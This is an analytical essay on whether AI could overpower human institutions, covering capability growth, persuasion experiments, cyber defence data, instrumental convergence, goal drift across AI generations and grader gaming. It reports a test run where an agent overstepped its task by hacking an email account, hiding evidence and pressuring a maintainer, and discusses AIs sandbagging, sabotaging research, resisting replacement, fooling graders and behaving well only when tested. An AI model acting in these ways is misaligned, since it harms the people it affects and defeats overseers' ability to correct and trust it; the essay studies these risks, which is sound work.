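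Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows, at most, that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. I think that's right, and it removes one objection to the claim that AI only modestly beyond humans could be deadly. But someone could accept it and still believe that AI would have to reach a thousand times the human level to be dangerous.

### Small advantages in long contests

A better reason to expect a low threshold is that a small advantage can decide a contest with many rounds. A side with a 55% chance of winning each round has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 rounds, and about a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001.

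Gwern's example is a match between Magnus Carlsen, at his highest rating, and the leading chess program of 2016. Based on their ratings, the program would be expected to score 94% per game. If that is its chance of winning each game, Carlsen would win a best-of-five match about once in 500 tries. A small edge can also matter outside games. An extra 1% a year on investments adds up to a fortune for a billionaire, and a delivery company with a profit margin of only a few percent gains a lot by cutting its costs 1–2%.

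These calculations assume that each round is independent, that no single round is decisive, and that the loser keeps playing by the same rules. But a losing government can change the rules, for example by closing a market or disconnecting a network.

A plan can also be likely to fail even when each step is likely to work. If a plan has twenty necessary steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success, it has only a 36% chance of working. Good average performance can hide this weakness. Turchin mentions the Go program AlphaGo, which won its first three games against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and then lost the fourth badly. AlphaGo still won the match, but one bad step in an attempt to overpower a government might expose the whole attempt. So a slight superiority should help most reliably in activities where an AI can fail often and carry on, such as making money, and least reliably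 in a single all-or-nothing confrontation.

### Intelligence and influence

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, argues in a blog post responding to Chollet's essay that clever people don't generally run the world. Some individuals have profoundly influenced history, he writes, but typically not through intelligence alone. He mentions William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy whose later life was rather sad. He expects that a program will soon have an IQ of 300, or whatever the maximum is, and he doesn't think the score should frighten anybody. The objection is serious because people who have commanded armies and governments had allies, offices, money and luck, which a high test score doesn't provide.

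Barak concedes, however, that simulating a population of even average humans, with more people and at higher speed, would accelerate science. He also thinks that people have a "nontrivial chance" of creating a technology that eventually destroys them. His objection therefore works against a lone genius like Sidis, but Karnofsky's argument doesn't need one, because it involves a hundred million copies of an AI.

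Another answer, from Gwern, is that differences in ability among people are tiny in absolute terms but still have strong effects over a lifetime, because small benefits accumulate across many decisions. This seems weaker to me, because a correlation between test scores and careers is compatible with what Barak says. Most people with very high scores never hold any power.

Power over the physical world also takes experiments, materials and institutions, which run at their own pace. A million copies could propose a million designs in an afternoon and then wait months for a factory to build one. The outside world is also hard to predict, and Turchin cites the suggestion that uncertainty grows so quickly that extra intelligence soon stops leading to more success. The forum post on human-level AGI largely assumes that simulations could replace physical tests, without explaining why. In its scenario,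 the copies develop a decisive technology in "virtual fast labs".

In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky replies that AIs could work through existing people and machines. They could earn money, recruit human allies with promises or threats, and operate equipment that companies and governments had given them because it was profitable. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the internet, and he thinks we should worry about such a population.

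That explains how AIs without bodies could act, but it also means they would depend on human cooperation for some time, during which people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs could probably find somewhere safe from shutdown, though he calls his account of how they might do it necessarily speculative.

### Persuasion in 2026

If AIs would need human helpers, it matters how persuasive the AIs are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

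The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public. The AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did, so by this measure its lead over them was larger than their lead over the public. None of the 275 humans had an estimated effect above the AI's average. In a separate experiment, the AI increased donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

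The AI's advantage came from quantity. When the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits, and about 12 with them. People could barely tell which claims were accurate, and inaccurate ones seemed to persuade about as well. This is a small-scale example of what Karnofsky describes, in which an AI with ordinary ability beats the best humans by working much faster.

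Among people the researchers contacted again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

The participants had also agreed to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

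Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In terms of support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion had an effect of about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation had an effect of about 21 points.

Lack of opportunity was only part of the reason. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added features to create more openings. But people whose earlier conversations offered more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, and their views moved no further. A passing remark seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more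 biased and were less willing to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to be restrained and changed only its instructions, not its training. A determined company or AI could push harder, but it would then be easier to catch.

Both experiments measure how far the average person moves on a policy question, which has limited bearing on whether AI could overpower a society. An AI looking for human allies would need only a few people to do something drastic, and an average over thousands of volunteers is almost no evidence of how many would. The results do count against the fear that a chatbot could change a whole population's opinions without anyone noticing. They leave open what AI could do with money, threats or a long friendship.

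### Defenders with AI

Better defences raise the danger threshold. A quadratic path with an initial growth rate of 100% a year takes 4.3 years to reach a fixed threshold of 10, but 6.7 years if the threshold rises by 10% a year. If the threshold doubles every two years, the quadratic path never reaches it, while an exponential path with the same starting rate reaches it after about three and a half years. So slower growth could provide lasting protection, but only if defences keep improving by a large percentage every year.

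Defenders might win, because they have AI as well. Companies and governments own most of the computing power, control the buildings that house it and have the law on their side. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky says that having 90% of the resources on the side of good has usually been enough to win, and that responsible companies could use their own AIs to detect and counter rogue ones. This is probably the best reason to doubt the fourth premise.

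His earlier essay had already replied to part of it. A balance of power among many AI systems protects people only if those systems don't cooperate against them. If the AIs guarding a network have the same aims as the AIs attacking it, adding guards makes things worse. The strength of the defence therefore depends on whether people can trust their own systems, as well as on how capable those systems are.

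Software security is the field where attackers and defenders both already use AI heavily. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports that organizations recorded more than 100,000 new security flaws between January and mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck says researchers found most of them with AI's help.

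So far attackers have not kept up with the number of new flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) compares newly exploited flaws with newly published ones. The ratio was 1.4% in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers were no more likely to exploit flaws that AI helped to find, having exploited 14 out of 1,061, or 1.3%. Garrity concludes that, for now, giving defenders access to advanced models is more likely to help them than to help attackers.

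Even if attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, they exploit twice as many when the number of flaws doubles and the share stays the same. In Garrity's data, exploited flaws rose by only 10% from the previous six months, while published flaws rose by 45%. But attackers often take months or years to use a flaw, so the figures for recent ones will rise. The median time from publication to known exploitation also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

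Google's researchers reached a less reassuring conclusion from a narrower count. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in the whole of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. They think attackers may be using AI mainly to study published fixes and then attack organizations that haven't installed them. In one case, an AI agent working for a security firm discovered a serious flaw, which helped defenders first. But one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more had joined within a week.

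These counts are only indirect evidence about the fourth premise, because they describe human attackers, who are limited in number and mostly want money or secrets. A low exploited share may therefore reflect the number of criminals as much as the quality of the defences. A patient attacker also needs only one usable flaw in each target. But breaking into computers falls far short of controlling a country, whose people can disconnect machines, restore backups and send soldiers to a data centre. Karnofsky, who does worry about a takeover, considers both cyberattacks and persuasion overrated as AI risks and thinks the main concern is AI that does research and development.

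### Warning from weaker systems

Even if all four premises are true, there is still hope, because weak AI systems should come before strong ones, and people should catch the weak ones that behave badly. A system that tries to seize power too early will fail in public, and people will then take precautions before a stronger one arrives. The Hugging Face incident fits this picture well, since the agents were capable enough to do something alarming but not enough to do much damage.

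In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to act together and win. By 2025 he was describing a worse possibility, that a misaligned AI's best strategy might be to do nothing but be as helpful, honest and harmless as possible, while people voluntarily put it in charge of more and more and made it more powerful. Safety researchers would then have little evidence beyond ambiguous signs inside the model.

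This strategy requires a lot of patience from every copy of every misaligned system, including early ones with poor judgement. Some would probably give themselves away. But the warnings would come from the clumsy and impatient systems, so a year without warnings would not be good evidence that the more careful ones were safe.

The large number of copies that makes human-level AI dangerous could also make it useful. Karnofsky thinks that even a few months with such systems could yield "millions of person-years" of work on alignment, risk measurement and security before anything much smarter exists. He thinks fairly simple measures might be enough to get honest work out of them, because they might be somewhat misaligned without all seeking power. He therefore wants to make a takeover very hard, or basically impossible, while AI is still near the human level. If humanity remains as reckless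 as it is now, he puts the odds of things going well at about 50-50.

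## How the outcome depends on the system's goals

The growth equation dA/dt = kA^p has no term for what a system does with its capability. Two systems could follow the same curve to the same level, and one could design vaccines while the other seized the laboratories. Capability growth alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a system will be harmful or beneficial.

The risk is roughly the chance that a system could overpower human institutions multiplied by the chance that it would try if it could. Suppose the danger threshold is 10, and there is a 30% chance that a system beyond it would try. On the paths compared earlier, exponential growth reaches 10 after 2.3 years and quadratic growth after 4.3. The risk rises from zero to 30% on both paths, but two years later with quadratic growth. If the chance of trying were 0.1%, the risk would be at most 0.1% on both. The extra two years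 lower the final risk only if people use them to make the system's goals safer or the defences stronger.

### Four combinations

A system is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend, and misaligned if its aims conflict with what they or humanity want. The table assumes that fast and quadratic growth start at the same rate and that both eventually pass the danger threshold.

| | Aligned goals | Misaligned goals |
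|---|---|---|
| Exponential or faster growth | Large benefits come quickly, but institutions have little time to adapt and the leading project may gain unchecked power | People may lose control before they notice a fault |
| Quadratic growth | Similar benefits come later, and rivals stay closer together | People have longer to find the fault, but lose control eventually if they don't |

The aligned cases can still go badly, because the people who control the system may want to do harm. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, warns that people could deliberately use AI for bioterrorism or chemical warfare even if it never improved itself. An obedient system could also strengthen dictators, who have always needed soldiers, police and officials, some of whom refused orders. Millions of copies of the system could do that work without refusing. Developers could train a system to reject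 unlawful orders, but whoever controls the training could remove that restraint.

Quadratic growth gives some protection here, because a one-year lead over a rival shrinks in relative terms over time. It protects citizens much less if their government controls all the capable systems.

If the system is misaligned, slower growth gives people more time to correct it. But it also gives more time to the patient, well-behaved kind of system that Karnofsky worries about. By the time such a system passes the threshold, it could already be running things that people can't easily take back.

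### Can a very intelligent system have terrible goals?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. If this is right, intelligence alone would not stop a machine from doing something monstrous, though many people first assume it would. In Bostrom's well-known example, a factory owner tells a powerful AI to make as many paper clips as possible. The AI turns the planet into paper clips, because being good at achieving goals doesn't make it question this one.

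The neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made the same point in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he called the gap between being intelligent and wanting what people want the "central difficulty".

One objection from moral philosophy is that there may be moral facts, and that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them and act on them. Salib says this would be good news if those facts matched human values. But an agent could discover a moral fact without caring about it, just as a con artist can understand that fraud is wrong and still commit it. Even a machine that did care might conclude that morality requires something most people would hate.

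A more important limit of the thesis is that it concerns which goals are possible, not which ones developers are likely to produce. Companies train models on an enormous amount of human writing and then reward them for being helpful, and this seems to have had some effect. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". evhub would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after long, well-informed reflection over what a median human would want, though it would be a close call. evhub is still very worried about future systems, so this is no reason to relax, but it does count against treating the goals of real systems as a random draw from everything that orthogonality allows.

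### Why many goals could lead to the same behaviour

Instrumental convergence is the argument that links capability to danger across a wide range of goals, not just a few strange ones. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set it out in 2008, and Bostrom developed it. According to this argument, certain intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. A system that wants to make paper clips, cure cancer or prove theorems will usually do better if it stays switched on, keeps its present goal and has more resources, so it has reason to pursue these aims even without an instinct for survival or a love of power.

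MIRI's *The Problem* explains this with the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person who gets in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall is. Shutting the AI down or changing its goal would leave the ball where it is, so a system powerful enough to prevent either would have a reason to do so. MIRI adds that the same mechanism makes an AI persist at long, difficult tasks and resist interference.

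In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test the idea. Gallow supposes that an AI's desires are random and asks which choices a rational AI would then tend to make. Gallow finds that it would tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and keep more options open for later, but finds no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Gallow concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

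A small example shows why an AI would tend to keep its choices open. Suppose that being shut down leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the AI choose among nine others. If the AI ranks all ten at random, its favourite is among those nine 90% of the time, so 90% of random goals favour staying on. But the 90% doesn't measure how many of those goals would favour killing somebody to stay on, since an attempt might fail and leave the AI with no choices. To conclude that the AI would overpower humanity, we also need to know what else it could do and how likely it would be to win.

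Defenders of instrumental convergence have two good replies. First, money and power are useful largely because they leave choices open, so Gallow's third tendency may restore much of an AI's reason to seek resources in the situations that matter. Second, a more capable AI is less likely to fail if it tries to take power, which weakens one of the main reasons not to try. The second reply makes the danger depend on capability again, because a misaligned system might cooperate sincerely while cooperation is its best option, then stop once it is more capable, even though its goals haven't changed.

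Assuming that a system's goals are random could overstate or understate the danger. Training could produce much safer goals than random ones, for instance goals that include a strong aversion to deceiving people. It could also produce more dangerous ones, because companies want systems that keep going when something blocks them.

### Systems without long-range goals

Perhaps developers could avoid the problem by building AI with no long-range goals. It would answer a question or finish an afternoon's work and then stop, so it would have little reason to gather resources it would never use.

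MIRI replies that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour, because a system can finish a months-long project only if it keeps pursuing the same target and adapts its plans to repeated surprises. MIRI says that people who find chatbots harmless because they don't seem to want anything also tend to notice that chatbots are bad at long projects, but may miss the connection. It expects companies to remove this weakness because customers will pay for systems that can handle long projects.

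MIRI's own example of a relentless system is the chess program Stockfish, which always plays to win and changes its plans at once when something blocks them. But Stockfish has never tried to stop anyone from turning off the computer, because its goal and its model of the world cover only the chessboard. Persistence is therefore safe within narrow enough bounds, but it is unclear whether such bounds can survive in a system that has information about servers, passwords and people. A limited time horizon also reduces the danger, because finishing a week-long task rarely requires taking over the world, which would be slow and risky. It helps less if AI systems become able to gain power quickly or if companies ask them to run a business for ten years.

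Salib points out that even modest tasks can have dangerous solutions. An AI told to remove all the dust from one room might take the furniture apart to make sure none is left, or use huge amounts of resources checking its work repeatedly.

A real case is less extreme but more worrying. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the testers had switched off its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations.

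In the lectures that Field reports, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, described what appears to be one of these runs. The agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub. When a human maintainer became an obstacle, it hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as a user of the software to pressure the maintainer, and hacked an email account.

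The task was short, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent wanted power for later. It deceived people because they were preventing it from getting the data, much as in MIRI's example of the ball and the hill. The conditions were unusual because the testers had given it a hacking task and turned its safeguards off, and 34 of the 43 runs had no such result. Still, the case shows that a system can treat people as obstacles without having a long-range goal.

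### The claim that wrong goals would be lethal

MIRI's strongest claim is that building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be "lethally dangerous". By superintelligence it means AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. It expects human extinction if researchers build such a system with anything like today's methods. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively and soon.

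This argument depends little on the shape of growth. MIRI expects AI to improve itself faster and faster, but it also gives reasons to expect superhuman AI that don't require this, such as the speed of transistors and the ease of adding hardware. On MIRI's view, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be just as lethal if it came from quadratic growth.

The claim depends much more on how training produces goals. MIRI says that developers grow modern AI instead of designing it. They can reward behaviour, but they have no method for giving a system a particular goal or checking that it has one. Training therefore tends to produce stand-ins for the intended goal. Evolution, for example, selected people for having descendants, but people want things like sweet and fatty food, which used to be nutritious and is now often junk food.

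Salib describes an experiment in which something similar happened to an AI. Researchers trained it in a virtual world where it needed keys to open chests. They rewarded it only for opening chests, but there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. They then moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it needed only half of them. During training, nobody could have told from its behaviour whether its goal was to open chests or collect keys.

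This is good evidence that training can produce unintended goals, but a system with unintended goals could simply be too cautious or too fond of long explanations. MIRI argues that many goals are safe at low capability but dangerous when a very capable system pursues them to the limit, and that a system with only some of our values could violate the rest. That is a serious worry about goals that give people no weight. But a system that cares about people even slightly might give up very little by sparing them, given how much else it could have, so 90% seems too confident for the whole range of wrong goals.

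Such an outcome would not be good even if people survived it. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks many people would probably die. Even if they didn't, he says, it would end human self-determination.

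MIRI also doubts that slower growth would be enough to solve the problem. It says that many of the difficulties with superintelligence don't appear in weaker systems, so developers would have to solve them on the first critical try. To the extent that this is true, people would learn less than they hope from extra years spent studying weak models. But the tests of Mythos 5 suggest that at least some of the difficulties, such as deception in pursuit of a task, appear early.

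### Keeping goals across generations

Recursive self-improvement adds a problem that a single powerful system wouldn't have, because the goals have to stay the same each time one system hands over to the next. In Forethought's paper on growth dynamics, Ord warns that goals could be corrupted deliberately. They could also change by accident, as in the keys and chests example.

Suppose each generation keeps its predecessor's goals with probability 0.99, independently of earlier generations. The chance that the goals stay the same through fifty generations is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 0.61. So a process that looks very reliable at each step has almost a 40% chance of ending with different goals.

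The table shows how the number of generations needed for a hundredfold rise in capability depends on how much each generation adds.

| Gain per generation | Generations needed | Chance that the original goals survive |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 233 | 10% |
| 10% | 49 | 61% |
| 50% | 12 | 89% |
| 100% | 7 | 93% |

The same growth curve can involve different numbers of handovers from one generation to the next. Suppose each handover has a 99% chance of preserving the system's goals. A quadratic path from 1 to 100 might consist of nine yearly steps (to 4, 9, 16 and so on), which would give the goals a 91% chance of surviving, or of 49 steps of about 10% each, which would give them a 61% chance. Both versions would look the same on a chart of capability over time. With a new generation every week, there would be 520 handovers in ten years, and the chance of survival would be about 0.5%. Under singular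 growth, infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, so the chance would fall toward zero as the singularity approached.

A few large jumps look safer in the table only because it gives every handover the same 99% chance of survival, whatever the size of the jump. A system twice as capable as its predecessor probably differs from it more than one that is 10% better, and people would have no intermediate models to learn from. If a doubling carried the same risk as the seven or so 10% steps it replaces, the chance of survival over a hundredfold rise would be about 61% for any step size.

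It is also a strong assumption that failures in different generations are independent. If a training method either preserves goals every time or fails at the first attempt, and there is a 99% chance that it preserves them, then the goals still have a 99% chance of surviving fifty generations. Correcting failures would also improve the odds. If people caught and reversed nine out of ten failures before the next handover, each generation would have a 0.1% chance of failure, and the goals would have a 95% chance of surviving fifty generations.

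Each generation might be better than the last at preserving goals. If the chance of failure started at 1% and halved with each generation, goals would have about a 98% chance of surviving any number of generations. This is the optimistic picture of AI systems that help with alignment research. It requires systems to get better at passing on goals as their other abilities improve. It also requires the early systems to have goals worth passing on, because a misaligned system that became very good at preserving goals would make its own permanent.

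### Would an AI choose to improve itself?

The difficulty of preserving goals might protect people. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that an AI unsure of its successor's goals has the same reason to worry about that successor as humans have to worry about AI. (Words such as "want" and "fear" can be metaphors here, he says, because the argument needs only that a system acts as if it had such states.)

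Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and decides to build a better version of itself. If it gives the new system a copy of its own programmed objective, and that objective rewards each system only for the clips it makes itself, the original has created a stronger competitor for steel. Sharing a single objective doesn't solve the problem either, because training may teach the original to value bending metal and its successor to value casting it. The original can't simply copy its learned goals into the successor, because they are spread over billions of numbers that neither people nor AI can yet interpret.

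Salib argues that what happens next depends on when AI gains the abilities to improve itself, to recognize the risk from a misaligned successor, and to align that successor. He expects recognizing the risk to be the easiest, since most people can follow the argument, while few can advance AI research and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that an AI that could improve itself but not align the result would wait, and that progress will level off for a time at roughly the human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

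A simple calculation suggests that caution is not always the rational choice. If the AI values its present situation at 1, a more capable successor with the same goals at 10, and a successor with different goals at 0, it does better on average by improving itself whenever the chance of preserving its goals is above 10%. With a 61% chance of preserving them over fifty generations, it should hold back only if success would be worth less than about 1.7 times what it has now. For Salib's AI to hold back, it must therefore either value success only slightly more than its present situation or regard a misaligned successor as much worse than no successor.

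Waiting is also risky for an AI because, as Salib notes, people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. If an AI expected an 80% chance of being replaced by a system with different goals, its present situation would be worth only 0.2 in the same calculation, and it would gain by improving itself at any chance of success above 2%. Salib takes the threat of replacement as a further reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but it is at least as good a reason for an AI to gamble on building its own successor first.

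Some improvements carry less risk to the AI's goals. Salib accepts that better hardware would be a relatively low-risk route, though people would be more likely to notice a chip factory being built. He also argues that exact copies of an AI with self-centred goals would compete with one another. Copies that cared about a result in the world, whoever achieved it, would not have that problem. If speed and numbers alone can make AI dangerous, an AI could become dangerous without building a smarter successor that might not share its goals.

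The hardest case for Salib is an AI that learns to align its successors with itself before people learn to align AI with human goals. Such an AI would improve itself immediately and as far as it could. Salib answers that this is likely only if alignment is easier than improving AI, in which case people would probably solve alignment soon too. But he concedes that people could build superhuman systems directly, without any AI choosing to improve itself, and that these systems would probably solve alignment before people did.

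This concession matters a great deal in practice, because companies, not AI systems, decide whether to build the next model. Since Salib's paper appeared in May 2024, companies have given AI a growing share of their research, and METR attributes most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace of improvement to AI's growing role. Progress has sped up instead of levelling off. This doesn't refute Salib's argument about incentives, since today's systems may lack stable goals to protect or any means of refusing, but it does suggest that any reluctance they have does little to slow progress.

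If AIs did more to slow AI progress, that would be alarming in its own way. Salib suggests that AIs might cooperate to stop people from improving AI. They could corrupt data, add bugs or produce false results that lead researchers into dead ends. He presents this as a way AIs might save humanity from itself, but developers would rightly treat it as sabotage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a similar threat, "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does poor work across many tasks.

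### Training that rewards gaming the grader

In November 2026, Christiano warned about systems that companies are building now. He told the Toronto audience that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. According to Wells, he described the risk as "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview published days later (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%.

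Christiano's concern about goals comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method he helped invent that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. A model can usually get high ratings by helping people, but it can also get them by fooling the raters, and he and Hinton say that models are learning to do so.

Suppose a model's honest attempts at a task succeed 60% of the time, while a trick that exploits a gap in the grading gets full marks 90% of the time unless the grader spots it. If graders spot one trick in five, cheating gets full marks 72% of the time and training reinforces it. If they spot two in five, the figure falls to 54% and training favours honest attempts instead. As a model becomes more capable than its graders, they will probably spot fewer tricks. But its honest attempts should also improve, and at 95% success they would get full marks more often than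 cheating even if graders caught nothing. The pressure to cheat is therefore greatest on tasks that are still too hard for the model and too complicated for people to check, which include much of alignment research.

Growth of any shape could bring systems to this point, because reaching it depends on how far the model's ability exceeds the grader's. Christiano's dates, however, depend on very rapid progress, including about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down. Someone who expects slower growth can reasonably reject those dates, but the problem with grading would remain.

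### Safety that depends on weakness

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

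The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. Their judgement is compatible with Christiano's warning because they assessed existing models and he was mostly talking about future ones.

Anthropic bases its own case on both capability and goals, arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. It acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. Christiano also raised the problem of models recognizing tests in his lectures. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports him saying that systems already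 adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. If a model knows it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of good goals, but failure at a difficult task is still fairly good evidence of inability, unless the model failed on purpose.

This may be why arguments for safety rely so heavily on limited capability, but that reason stops applying once models become capable enough. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model could overpower people and a 30% chance that it would try if it could. The risk is 0.3%, which sounds low. If later models have the same goals and a 90% chance of being able to overpower people, the risk is 27%. Linear, quadratic and exponential growth would all lead to this increase if they continued until models were that capable, and only the date would differ. If the chance of trying were 0.1% instead, the risk would never exceed 0.1%,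 however capable the models became.

The margin already appears to be shrinking. In 2025, Anthropic described the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models as "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A year later, Anthropic described the risk from misaligned models as "low", although the two reports did not assess exactly the same thing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

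Once limited capability no longer keeps the risk low, something else will have to. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. If two approaches each had even odds and failed independently, there would be a 75% chance that at least one worked. But they might well fail together, since a model that could fool one set of human checks could probably fool another. Christiano's remaining hope is that AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion, which would mean relying on research by systems whose goals nobody has been able to verify.
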